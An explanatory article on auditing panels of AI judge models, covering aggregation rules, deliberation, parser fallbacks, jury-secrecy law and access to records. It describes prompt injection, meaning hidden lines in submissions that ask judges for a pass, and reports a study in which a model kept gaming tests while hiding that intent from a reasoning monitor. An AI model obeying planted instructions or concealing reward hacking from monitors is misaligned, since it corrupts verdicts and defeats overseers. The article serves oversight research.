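# Auditing how panels of AI models reach their grades and votes

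## What is a panel of AI judges, and what does it leave behind?

A judge model is a language model that scores, compares or labels a text, most often one written by another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and reported that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. A panel is two or more judge models whose scores or votes are combined into one decision, and each model on it is a panellist. Panels now grade benchmark answers, review papers, label data and settle disputes. People who must accept or defend such a decision may want to know how the panel reached it. How much they can find out depends first on the panel's design, because designs differ in what the models send one another and what the software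 keeps.

A judge grades in one of three ways, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) expresses as functions. In single-point scoring, the judge J rates one answer, a (score = J(a)). In reference-based scoring, it also receives a reference answer, r, that contains what a good answer should contain (J(a, r)). In pairwise scoring, it picks the better of two answers (J(a, b)). Researchers commonly run a pairwise comparison in both orders, since an answer's position can affect the preference. Anyone checking a reference-based grade later can compare it with the reference, but a single-point grade has no reference and rests on the prompt and whatever notion of quality the model has learned.

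Panels use several judges mainly because a single judge brings the same faults to every item. When Verga and colleagues had GPT-4 rank models on a set of hard chat prompts, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked that version fourth. GPT-4's grades also shifted with the wording of the prompt. Its agreement with human graders was measured by Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 is no better than chance. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4's κ with human graders was 0.518 with a bare prompt and 0.725 with worked examples and an instruction not to overthink. The same instruction made GPT-3.5, an older and smaller model, grade much worse.

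### Independent votes and a rule

Verga and colleagues at the AI developer Cohere proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators" as the remedy. Their panel consisted of three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model graded the same answer independently. The harness (the software that calls the models, passes messages between them and writes the record) then applied an aggregation rule, which turns votes or scores into a verdict. The panel's score is f(j(a) : j ∈ P), where P is the set of judges, j(a) is judge j's score for answer a, and f is the aggregation rule.

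On three sets of factual questions, the panel's κ with human graders was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. At the prices of the time, GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much as all three small models together. The panel's errors were also more even across the models it graded, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. These results are limited evidence for panels as such, because each small model beat GPT-4 by itself on the first two sets, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on the third. The prompt also did not suit GPT-4. Better wording brought it level with GPT-3.5 on the first set, though still below the panel.

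The rule f usually gets too little attention. Verga and colleagues averaged the judges' scores on a five-point scale and used what they call "max voting" for right-or-wrong questions. If only one judge of three marks an answer correct, the answer fails if "max" means the most common verdict but passes if it means the highest score. Their remark that three judges on a five-point scale often produce no clear majority suggests that they meant the most common verdict, but an auditor should not have to infer this. Other panels use stricter rules. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of panels that check database queries, the panel accepts a query only when every judge agrees.

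Counting votes also overstates how much information a panel holds, because panellists tend to be wrong on the same items, which is called error correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

Different items may also go to different judges. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) describes pipelines that mix general judge prompts with reward models (models that score how good an answer is), safety classifiers and deterministic checkers such as unit tests. Its method uses a small labelled sample to find which candidates add nothing to the judges already chosen, which help on items generally, and which help on only one kind of item. The harness drops the redundant judges and calls the specialists only for the kind of item they help with. On LLMBar,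 a preference test with ordinary and adversarial subsets, this gave 73.3% accuracy with about 3.5 judges per item, compared with 66.9% when all seven were called. On two other test sets, the method stopped at a single judge. To review a grade from such a pipeline, an auditor has to know which judges the harness called for that item and why.

### Discussion before the vote

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already tried deliberation in *ChatEval*, where panellists send one another messages before their final votes. Every panellist in a ChatEval group runs on the same model, but the harness gives each a different role description. Each panellist writes a message about the two answers being compared, and the harness pastes the others' messages into that panellist's prompt before it writes again. After a fixed number of turns, the harness takes a majority vote, or an average if the task calls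 for scores. Nobody instructs the panellists to reach a consensus.

Chan and colleagues tested three ways of passing the messages on:

- The panellists write one after another, so that a later speaker has read the earlier ones.
- They all write at once in each round, which removes the effect of speaking order.
- They all write at once, and an additional model summarises the round and puts its summary into everyone's prompt.

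Taking turns worked best with ChatGPT, at 60% agreement with the human verdicts against 55% for each of the other two methods. The choice of method also affects which records an auditor needs. When a summariser relays the discussion, panellists respond at least partly to a paraphrase by a model that has no vote, so a file containing only the panellists' own messages would omit part of what influenced them.

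The gains from discussion were modest. A single ChatGPT judge matched the human majority on 53.8% of the 80 questions, and two judges in discussion matched it on 60.0%, a gain of five questions. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%, a gain of only two questions, which could be due to luck. Individual human annotators scored between 68.8% and 76.3%. When Chan and colleagues gave both ChatGPT panellists the same role description, the gain disappeared, and longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

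This design adds a transcript to the record, containing the panellists' messages and stated reasons. Chan and colleagues print an abridged one, in which three panellists named Alice, Bob and Carol compare two answers to a question about coping with stress. Alice prefers the second answer for its detail. Bob agrees, then asks whether the shorter one might serve some readers better. Carol calls the answers equally good. Alice keeps to the second answer, Bob now finds merit in both, and the discussion ends in a tie, matching the human annotators' verdict. The transcript shows that Bob's position changed, but it is harder to attribute the change to Carol, because Bob had raised the point about brevity before Carol wrote anything.

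### Votes passed to an adjudicator

A panel can also leave its disagreements to an adjudicator, a model or person who reads the panellists' votes and reasons and makes the final decision. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) built a panel of this kind to study AI agents that write finite element programs, which engineers use to compute how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. They wanted to know what had been wrong with the agents' own checking in the 249 runs where an agent submitted code that failed the independent tests.

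For each run, the harness assembled a package containing the task, the agent's recorded steps, the submitted code, a correct version and the test results. It removed information about which model had written the code. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each read the package separately and labeled it using a codebook of six kinds of checking failure, such as testing too few cases or changing a test to fit a wrong answer. A judge could give a run several labels. It wrote a short rationale for each label and could flag uncertainty.

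The harness then compared the three sets of labels. In 104 runs the sets were identical, and that set became final. The other 145 runs went to GPT-6 Astra, which received the original package and all three judges' labels, rationales and flags under anonymous identifiers. It was instructed not to take a majority vote or defer to any one judge. It could remove labels or add one that none of the three had proposed.

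So in 58% of the runs, the final answer is one model's decision and cannot be worked out from the three votes alone. That share is partly due to a strict test for agreement, since one extra label from one judge was enough to send a run to the adjudicator. Within individual categories, the judges agreed moderately to strongly, with values between 0.551 and 0.880 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. The codebook drew on a human review of more than 20 failed runs, and Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges and the adjudicator may still have misclassified cases.

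Two technical details affect any later check. The harness retried a request if it failed or returned an invalid response, up to three attempts, and kept one valid classification per judge. Hamdi and colleagues also did not set a temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or a seed, which helps make random choices repeatable. A second run of the same panel could therefore produce different labels even if no one made a mistake.

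The adjudicator can be a person instead of a model. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a system for monitoring legal compliance in which judge models specialise in particular requirements. If the spread of their scores exceeds a set threshold, a person decides. Dussert leaves testing this signal to later work.

### What one decision leaves behind

The record is everything that the harness or anyone else stores about a decision. A full record for a panel that deliberates would contain the following.

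| Trace | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Input | The material exactly as each model received it, after any trimming, reformatting or reordering |
| Prompts | The grading instructions, the codebook or rubric, and any role description |
| Model versions and settings | Which model answered, from which host, with what temperature, seed and output limit |
| Raw outputs | Each model's full answer, including the answers that the harness rejected |
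| Reasoning traces | The text a model produces while working towards its answer, also called chain of thought |
| Messages | What each panellist sent, who received it, and in what order |
| Parser status | Whether the harness could read a verdict in the answer, and what it did if it could not |
| Votes | Each panellist's vote or score in every round |
| Aggregation step | The rule, the threshold, the treatment of ties, and the adjudicator's decision if there is one |

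Parser status is worth recording because parsing failures are common. Dussert's judges were small models running on a laptop, and they returned malformed or incomplete answers more often when they reasoned before answering. Large models can fail in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a June 2026 guide for developers, a model can use its whole output allowance on reasoning and stop before producing any visible text. The harness must then try again, leave the vote blank or enter a default verdict, known as a parser fallback.

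Model versions can also disappear. One of the coding models that Hamdi and colleagues tested went out of service at its host during the study. The researchers could finish the remaining runs with other hosts because the developer had published the model's weights. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it.

Whoever runs the harness can keep most of what the table lists, but not the reasoning traces of closed models. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* (as of November 2026) states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, Claude Opus 5.5 and most other current Claude models return no summary, only an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the developer sends it back to continue a conversation. Asking for the reasoning in the judge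 prompt is not a reliable workaround, because several current models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the visible answer.

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 describes much the same arrangement. Developers don't receive the raw reasoning, but they can request a summary. They can also get encrypted reasoning for later turns and a count of the tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) used in reasoning. An earlier OpenAI article, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini also returns only the final output by default, and developers can request "thought summaries".

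In the finite element study, a reader could examine the rationale that Claude Opus 5.5 gave for a label, but nobody outside Anthropic, including Hamdi and colleagues, can see the reasoning that came before it.

### Five panellists and a hidden line

Outside influence is anything that moves a panel's verdict other than the task, the legitimate evidence and the panellists' own arguments. One possible source is an injected instruction, also known as prompt injection, which is text in the material being judged that is meant to command the judge model. If every panellist ignores the instruction, there is no outside influence. Outside influence can also occur without a command. When Dussert changed the order of the questions on the judges' checklists, agreement with the annotated answers fell by up to 25 percentage points.

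In an invented example, five panellists, A to E, grade a submission, which needs three votes to pass. They vote, exchange one round of messages, and vote again.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fails, 3 to 2 |
| After messages | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | passes, 3 to 2 |

A reviewer later finds a line in the submission, hidden from human readers, that asks for a pass. B may have been persuaded by an argument or influenced by the hidden line, or its verdict may have been recorded wrongly.

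The result depended heavily on the panel's design. If the five judges had voted independently, as in the panel of Verga and colleagues, the first vote would have stood and the submission would have failed. Under a unanimity rule, it would have failed in both rounds. The procedure of Hamdi and colleagues would have sent it to an adjudicator, who could have passed or failed it regardless of the votes.

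Saying that an argument persuaded B can mean just that B would have voted fail again without it, with everything else the same. The transcript may well contain a good argument from C, and B may cite it. That is consistent with persuasion, but B might also have changed its vote for another reason and then written a plausible justification.

The hidden line could have affected the result in more than one way. If B's input contained the line from the start, B voted fail once in spite of it, which is weak evidence against a direct effect on B. But B may have received the submission again before the second vote, or C may have repeated the line's content in a message as though it were part of the grading instructions. The line may also have led C and E to vote pass in the first round. If so, outside influence decided the outcome even if B changed its vote for a good reason, and a reviewer who looked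 only at B's changed vote would miss that influence.

A recording error is the easiest of the three to check. B's second answer may have been a fail that the harness misread as a pass, or an unreadable answer for which it entered a pass by default. The reviewer can check by comparing B's raw second answer with the stored vote, but only if the harness kept the raw answer.

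## Should a panel's deliberation be secret or open?

Whether a panel's deliberation should be secret depends on whom it would be kept secret from. A harness can hide the panellists' votes from one another, hide the deliberation from the people whose work the panel judges, or hide it from auditors who check decisions afterwards. An operator can choose each of these without the others. For example, a panel could vote by sealed ballot and then publish everything, or its members could talk freely and publish nothing, roughly as a human jury does. An argument that works for one kind of secrecy often fails for another.

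### Hiding votes from the other panellists

The statistical case for sealing first votes is that copying makes a majority less reliable. Suppose three panellists each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the second and third panellists see the first vote and copy it, the panel is right only 80% of the time, and an auditor learns no more from a unanimous result than from the first vote. Real panellists fall somewhere between independence and copying. Kohli's nine judges supplied about as much information as two, which suggests that models' votes can be almost as redundant as copies even before the models exchange a word. Sealing votes stops the harness from adding shared errors by showing panellists one another's votes, but it can't remove the errors that the models already share.

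Sealed votes also help a later reviewer. In the invented case of the five panellists, the harness stored B's vote before any messages went out. Without that record, the reviewer would not have known that B later changed its vote.

However, panellists who read one another's arguments may correct mistakes. The ChatGPT panels of Chan and colleagues did slightly better when panellists wrote in turn than when they all wrote at once. This is a reason to allow discussion, but the harness can still collect votes first and then let the panellists talk in whatever order works best. This takes one extra call per panellist.

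A panellist that sees its own earlier "fail" vote in its prompt may defend it. The harness could take the first vote in a separate call and leave it out of later prompts, but the panellist's two votes would then come from separate runs, and it might switch without having read anything new. Sealing first votes still seems worthwhile on any panel that deliberates, because without them nobody can tell whether the discussion changed anyone's vote.

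### Hiding the deliberation from the people judged

The most practical reason for this kind of secrecy is to protect answer keys. A rationale that explains why an answer is wrong often gives away the right one, so an operator who published rationales for a test would soon have to write new questions. This applies only to keys the operator plans to reuse. The operator can withhold the passages that reveal the key, or publish them once the question is retired.

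Privacy is a reason to keep a panel's deliberation from the public, but usually not from the person who submitted the work. Panellists quote from what they judge, so publishing their deliberation could expose a medical complaint or an unpublished paper. Privacy is a reason to withhold the transcript from the submitter only in pairwise comparison, where the submitter would also see the panel's discussion of someone else's work.

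The hardest objection to openness is that submitters can learn from transcripts what sways the graders and tailor their next submissions to it. This is harmless when an author learns that the graders want a control experiment and runs one. But an author may also learn that the panel rewards confident phrasing, and adopt it without improving the work. Someone who had planted an instruction in a submission could also check the transcript to see whether any panellist had noticed it.

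Secrecy slows this kind of learning but does not stop it, because a person who can submit fifty variants of a text can learn a good deal from the passes and fails alone. Limiting resubmissions probably does more to prevent it than hiding the reasons. If confident phrasing can sway a panel, hiding the panel's messages does not fix that fault and makes it harder for outsiders to notice.

Letting the people judged read the deliberation has a large practical advantage, because they know the material and have a motive to look for errors. An auditor who samples 1% of decisions will miss most of the errors. If a panellist writes that a paper lacks a control experiment that is in fact on page six, the author will spot the mistake at once. People who appeal without seeing the reasons can say little more than that the outcome was wrong. But people who have lost will find faults in a long transcript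 whether or not those faults affected the result.

### Hiding the deliberation from auditors

Most of these reasons for secrecy do not apply to auditors. An auditor does not plan to submit anything, can sign a confidentiality agreement, and may need the answer key to check the grades. The remaining reasons are expense, the operator's trade secrets and the risk of leaks, which grows with every copy of the answer key.

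The case against this secrecy is much stronger. A pass that came from a parser fallback looks like any other pass in the published verdict, and only someone with the raw outputs can find the mistake.

A more serious argument for keeping auditors out is that inspection might damage deliberation. Courts have accepted a version of that argument for human juries for more than two centuries.

### What courts may hear about a jury's deliberations

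In the United States, Rule 606(b) decides what a juror may tell a court after the verdict. As the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) set it out, a juror may not testify, in an inquiry into whether a verdict is valid, about anything said or done during deliberations, about the effect of anything on any juror's vote, or about any juror's mental processes. The court may not accept a juror's written statement on these matters either. The rule has three exceptions. A juror may testify about whether:

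- extraneous prejudicial information improperly came to the jury's attention;
- someone improperly brought an outside influence to bear on a juror;
- someone made a mistake in entering the verdict on the verdict form.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tanner v. United States* (1987) shows how much the rule can exclude. After a jury convicted Anthony Tanner and William Conover of fraud, two jurors came forward. One, Daniel Hardy, said in a sworn interview that seven jurors drank alcohol during lunch breaks, that he and three others regularly smoked marijuana, and that some jurors fell asleep during the trial. The Court held, by five votes to four, that jurors could not testify about this. It reasoned that voluntary drinking or drug use, like a virus or poor sleep, was not an influence from outside the jury.

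The Court accepted that inquiries of this kind would sometimes overturn verdicts reached by irresponsible jurors, and it did not claim that the verdict in this case was sound. But it doubted that the jury system could survive such inquiries. It warned that losing parties would pester jurors for evidence, that jurors would speak less frankly and hesitate to return unpopular verdicts, and that complaints could surface months after a case had closed.

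*Tanner* also explains that the place where something happened does not determine whether it is an internal or external matter. A newspaper that a juror reads inside the jury room is an external influence, while a juror's failure to understand the judge's instructions is an internal matter, even though the judge gives them in open court. Congress considered and rejected a broader rule that would have let jurors testify about objective misconduct. Under the rule it enacted, a juror cannot testify even about a "quotient verdict", in which jurors set a figure by averaging their individual figures. Averaging scores is the official aggregation rule of many panels of judge models.

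Thirty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). Two jurors had told defence counsel that a third expressed anti-Hispanic bias during deliberations against both the defendant and his alibi witness. The trial judge acknowledged the apparent bias but considered himself bound by Colorado's rule, which the Colorado Judicial Branch describes as virtually identical to the federal one. The Supreme Court reversed, five to three (SCOTUSblog, *Pena-Rodriguez v. Colorado*, 2017). It held that if a juror clearly states that he or she relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict, the trial court must be able to consider that statement.

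English law has been stricter. In *Regina v. Connor and another* (2004), better known as *R v Mirza*, the House of Lords held by four votes to one that evidence of what jurors said while deliberating is inadmissible after the verdict, even if it suggests that some of them were biased. Section 8(1) of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 also made it a contempt to "obtain, disclose or solicit" details of deliberations. Daly explains in *The Complaining Juror* that the Lords decided a court would not commit contempt by receiving such details, but left open whether a juror would do so by sending them in to expose an injustice. Parliament replaced section 8(1) for England and Wales in the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015. Disclosure is still a crime, but a juror may report suspected misconduct to certain officials, including judges, court staff and the police.

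The line between internal and external has critics in both countries. Huebner (2004), in *Beyond Tanner*, argues that it serves the stated reasons for secrecy badly, and *Becoming Penelopes*, a later law review note, attributes "muddied distinctions and inconsistent judgments" to Rule 606(b). Lord Steyn, who dissented in *Mirza*, gave an example. Prosecution counsel accepted that a court could hear evidence of jurors consulting a ouija board in the jury room, but felt obliged to argue that it could not hear evidence of them tossing a coin.

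### How far the comparison holds

Lord Steyn quoted three reasons for jury secrecy from Justice Arbour of the Supreme Court of Canada. Secrecy lets jurors speak candidly, makes verdicts final, and protects jurors from harassment and reprisals. Arbour did not find finality a convincing reason by itself.

Harassment is the easiest of these concerns to set aside, because a judge model has no family or home that anyone could threaten. Pressure can still reach the company that runs the panel or the developer that trains the models, and either could respond by changing a prompt or replacing a panellist. Secrecy, which protects jurors from pressure, would make this interference harder to detect and so could shield a company or developer that gave in.

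Finality matters for panels too, but a court cannot have the same jurors deliberate again with no memory of the first time. Lord Steyn quoted the legal scholar Sir John Smith on an earlier English case in which a juror had alleged racism. Smith wrote that because the court could not inquire, "we shall never know" whether the conviction was safe. An operator can often rerun an AI panel with and without a disputed passage and compare the results, so finality is a weaker reason to leave a panel's doubtful verdict alone.

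If a losing party can request re-runs and keep the best result, though, it has a reason to keep asking. Suppose a borderline submission has a 30% chance of passing each time the panel considers it. Its chance of passing at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An operator can prevent this by fixing the number of re-runs in advance and counting every result.

The comparison with juries is weaker for hidden instructions. Jury law can separate internal from external influences because a judge screens the evidence. Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence tells courts to conduct a jury trial, as far as practicable, so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury. Information that reaches jurors by another route is suspect for that reason alone. A panel of models usually has nobody to screen what it reads, so an interested party can address it directly by injecting instructions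 into the submission, the same document the panel is supposed to read as evidence.

*Tanner* partly solves this problem, because its test depends on the nature of the complaint and not on where the event happened. By that test, a sentence that gives a reason to think well of the work is evidence, and a sentence that commands the judge model is an outside influence, even if the two are side by side. Some sentences do both, however. For example, "Section 4 addresses the second item on your marking scheme" might be a helpful signpost or an attempt to win a mark that the section does not deserve.

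In the invented case of B's changed vote, Rule 606(b) would exclude testimony about C's argument but allow testimony about the hidden line, if the line counts as an outside influence. It would probably also allow testimony about a misread vote, which is much like a mistake on the verdict form. But a juror may testify only about whether an outside influence reached the jury, not about its effect on a vote. A reviewer bound by the same rule could establish that the hidden line reached B but could not ask B whether it had made any difference. If C had repeated the line in a message, the message would be a statement made during deliberations, although its content came from outside.

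The *Peña-Rodriguez* exception would not transfer well to AI panels either, because it depends on a clear statement of bias, and a model can treat two groups differently without ever writing one. An auditor can check for unequal treatment more directly by changing the name on a submission and running the panel again.

Even in law, jury secrecy is unusual. Lord Steyn pointed out that only 1% of criminal cases in England went before a judge and jury. In the rest, a court had to examine any substantial reasons to doubt the tribunal's impartiality, even if they emerged after the verdict. A panel that grades exams or reviews papers doesn't have a jury's special standing, so operators who want to keep its deliberation secret need a separate reason.

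### Does being read change what a model writes?

Of the reasons for keeping jury deliberations secret, protecting candour is the one that applies least predictably to AI panels. A juror may hold back an unpopular thought for fear of ridicule, but a model has no reputation to lose. Having an audience can affect what a model writes only if its prompt or training indicates that its transcripts will be read.

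An operator can easily test the effect of telling panellists that the submitter will read their messages, by running the same items with and without that sentence in the prompt and comparing the messages and votes. If the wording softens but the votes don't change, openness does little harm. If marks go up when panellists are told, that is a real reason to keep deliberation confidential, and it also shows a fault in the panel.

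Penalising a model during training for what its reasoning reveals is the greater danger. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests without doing the work. A second model read its reasoning traces and flagged the cheating, which the traces often described openly. When the researchers also penalised the flagged reasoning and continued training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the traces, so anyone reading them would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had stopped.

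As of September 2026, OpenAI says it hides reasoning traces from automated graders during training. The rationale is that a grader that can see the trace will reward traces that look good, and training will then produce more of them, regardless of what the model does in its answers. An auditor who reads traces afterward does not create this incentive as long as the audit's findings are never used as a training score.

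Reading a panel's transcript is much safer than rewarding panellists for what they say in it. If an operator fine-tunes its panellists to produce reasons that auditors rate as fair and thorough, the reasons will probably become more pleasing, but they may also become worse evidence of why the panel voted as it did. That evidence is already uncertain without such training. An operator who wants useful transcripts should reward accurate verdicts and leave the discussion unscored. This safeguard is imperfect, because models may still pick up habits from published transcripts that end up in later training data.

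### An open jury room in North Carolina

On October 24, 2025, the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), law students played the lawyers, the victim and the defendant without a script, and a university librarian fed the proceedings to the models as text in real time. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the exercise and acted as judge, based it on a real juvenile case he had defended. The fictional defendant, 17-year-old Henry Justus, had stood behind a younger student while someone else demanded money. The jury had to decide whether he had taken part in the robbery or had only been present.

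People watching could follow the models' exchange, which no one can do with a real jury. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, citing the victim's "immediate, consistent identification". Claude argued for acquittal from the start, and Grok said it was "torn". All three voted not guilty after several rounds, which took nearly 13 minutes according to Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. In the real case, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeal court had upheld the decision. One run of a simplified retelling, with no agreed right answer, can't show which verdict was better.

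Because the deliberation was open, critics could criticize specific parts of it. In *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025), a post for UNC's law and technology journal, NCJOLT, the law student Eli Lynn observed that the three models seemed to focus on whether mere presence amounts to helping and to ignore whether Justus knew the other people involved, from which a jury might have drawn an inference. This is one observer's impression, but anyone with the exchange can check it. If a human jury overlooked the same point, Rule 606(b) would prevent the jurors from saying so in court.

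Matthew Kotzen, who chairs the university's philosophy department, noticed that models gave confidence scores of around 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. He pointed out that if 0.55 is the probability of guilt, the vote should be not guilty, since a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the score might have expressed confidence in something else, such as the model's leaning or the label "undecided" itself. Everyone could see the score, but this didn't show them what it measured.

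Observers also could not learn what changed ChatGPT's position. In its final statement, ChatGPT called the record "ambiguous" on whether Justus had shared the intent or given any help, which was close to Claude's argument. Cade reports that ChatGPT changed its mind after receiving the other models' responses, but this does not show that the responses caused the change. ChatGPT might have reached the same view on a second reading without them. To find out, someone would have had to give it the same trial text again several times without the other models' messages.

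The courtroom audience also heard voices and saw faces, while the models received a transcription. A spectator who found the verdict strange would need that transcription to check whether a dropped word or a garbled answer had contributed to it. UNC's account names the three products but not the model versions or settings, so it doesn't give enough detail to repeat the deliberation.

### Graded access

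One way to combine these considerations is to give different people access to different parts of the record at different times. The English statute of 2015 does this in a small way by keeping jury deliberations from the public but letting a juror report a suspicion to an official. A panel of judge models could use the following arrangement.

| Who | What they may see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Other panellists | Votes and messages, under anonymous labels | Once the harness has stored every first vote |
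| The person judged | The verdict, the votes and the messages about their own work, without the answer key or other people's material | With the verdict |
| Auditors | The whole record, including what the operator withheld from others, with permission to run the panel again | At any time, under a duty of confidentiality |
| The public | The models on the panel, the aggregation rule, measured error rates and the number of verdicts overturned | At regular intervals |

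The person judged needs some protection against an operator who withholds too much. Rule 612 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers documents that witnesses use to refresh their memory, is a useful model. If one side claims that part of a document is unrelated to the case, the judge reads the document privately, removes whatever is unrelated and hands over the rest. If the other side objects, the court must preserve the removed part for the record. An auditor could do the same for a panel's transcript, so that the operator would not be the only one deciding what to remove.

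Graded access takes time, most of it probably spent on redaction. The panel of Hamdi and colleagues produced 747 judge classifications for its 249 runs, plus 145 decisions by the adjudicator. Checking each for material to withhold would take a person about 30 hours at two minutes apiece. A model could do the first pass, but it would read the same submissions, including any hidden instructions, and its mistakes would expose answer keys. Small operators may decide they don't have the time, and release nothing.

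Even if submitters see only their own transcripts, a hundred of them can pool those transcripts and work out much of what the operator wanted to keep secret about the graders' preferences. Operators could delay release or replace panellists from time to time, but delay hurts honest people who want to appeal, and old error rates are less informative about a panel with new members.

Under this arrangement, the person judged must also trust an auditor whose evidence they cannot see. That trust will be hard to earn if the operator chooses and pays the auditor. Letting the person nominate an expert to read the full record under the same duty of confidentiality would help those who can pay for one.

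The auditor's view would also be incomplete, because developers of closed models do not release the raw reasoning traces. An operator that wants auditors to read these traces has to run a panel of models with published weights itself, and the grading may be worse as a result.

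## What must be recorded before a verdict can be reviewed?

Even when a harness stores every vote, it may be impossible to explain the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judge models debate one another and saw accuracy rise sharply, but could not tell whether the debate was responsible.

### A debate that nobody could explain

The experiment used the preference test LLMBar, with the two answers in each comparison labelled A and B. Two judges each gave a verdict and then exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with published weights, debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. The gains were 30.5 and 28.9 points with two other strong partners. Pairs of models from the same family and pairs of two strong judges gained between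 0.5 and 5 points.

Yang and colleagues treat the gains as suggestive and do not attribute them to deliberation, even though the gains look like the effect of good arguments on a weak judge. This is because the harness stored only the verdicts, without the models' raw responses or a record of whether it had parsed them successfully. If it could not parse a judge's first answer, it entered "A". If it could not parse a later answer, it kept that judge's previous verdict.

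A parser fallback of this kind can produce a gain in measured accuracy without any persuasion. Suppose A is the better answer in half the comparisons, and a judge is right 90% of the time when the harness can read its answer. If 30% of its first-round answers are unreadable, its measured accuracy in that round will be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If its verdicts stay the same in later rounds but all its answers are readable, its measured accuracy will rise to 0.90.

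Fallbacks probably don't explain the whole effect. For the same judge to gain 31.7 points this way, about 79% of its first answers would have to be unreadable, which seems unlikely for a strong model. Qwen3-1.7B was right only 46.3% of the time when it judged alone, so entering "A" for its unreadable answers might even have raised its first-round score slightly. But nobody can measure the effect of the fallbacks without rerunning the experiment.

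The rule for later rounds can also hide changes. If a judge produces no readable answer in any round, the stored verdicts are A, A, A and A, so the judge appears to hold a firm opinion.

Even a real gain might not mean the debate improved either model's judgement. Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, reached 89.7% after debating GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0% on its own. The weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. The raw responses would at least show whether Qwen3-4B gave a reason when it changed its verdict.

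### How a fallback could change B's vote

In the invented case of the five panellists, the harness stored a fail and then a pass for panellist B, and the submission passed by three votes to two. Several different sequences of events could have put B's two votes in the record.

| B's first answer | B's second answer | What the harness did | Stored votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Read both correctly | Fail, pass |
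| Unreadable | Pass | Entered "fail" for the unreadable answer | Fail, pass |
| Fail | Unreadable | Entered "pass" for the unreadable answer | Fail, pass |
| Fail | "This does not pass" | Found the word "pass" and counted it | Fail, pass |

Suppose B used up its output allowance on reasoning before giving a first verdict, and the harness entered a fail. B's reasoning may have favoured the submission from the start. The final result would still follow the panel's rules, but a reviewer who searched C's messages for the argument that changed B's verdict could be trying to explain a change that never happened. The reviewer would also lose evidence about the hidden line, because B's first vote seemed to show that B had not followed the line on at least one occasion. If the harness supplied that vote, B may have followed the line both times.

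If B's second answer was the unreadable one, the verdict is wrong, because the submission needed three votes to pass and got only two, from C and E. The rule that Yang and colleagues used for later rounds would have prevented this error by leaving B's vote at fail. But if B had meant to write "pass" and garbled it, the same rule would have hidden B's change of mind.

A flag for failed parsing would expose both of these fallbacks but not the misread sentence in the last row, because the parser found a match there and reported success. That mistake would be visible only in B's raw answer.

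An operator can avoid defaults by recording an unreadable answer as an abstention, but the aggregation rule must then cover abstentions. If B abstains in the second round, the votes are two to two. The submission fails if it needs three passes, but if it needs a majority of the votes cast, the rule must include a way to break the tie.

### The minimum record

Yang and colleagues propose an audit trail for anyone who reports results from judge models. It includes:

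- the number of valid items, the number with readable verdicts, and the treatment of ties;
- the parser's success rate and the fallback rule;
- tests with the two answers in reverse order and with harmless padding added;
- for juries, the error correlation ρ as well as the number of votes, since their own repeated votes from one model were highly correlated;
- for debates, the raw outputs, the parser status and each round's verdicts;
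- paired statistical tests, with a correction for making many comparisons, and uncertainty intervals where possible.

Most of these items describe a whole evaluation. A student can't learn from a parser success rate of 98% whether the harness read the vote that failed her. Only the items for debates apply to a single decision, and a reviewer needs several more.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
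| Raw output of every call, including retries | What did B actually write? |
| Parser status and fallback rule | Did the harness read this vote or supply it? |
| Verdict in each round | When did the vote change? |
| Abstentions, refusals and failed calls | How many panellists really voted? |
| Exact rendered input | Did B receive the hidden line, and did the harness cut anything out? |
| Order of messages | Had C written its argument before B voted again? |
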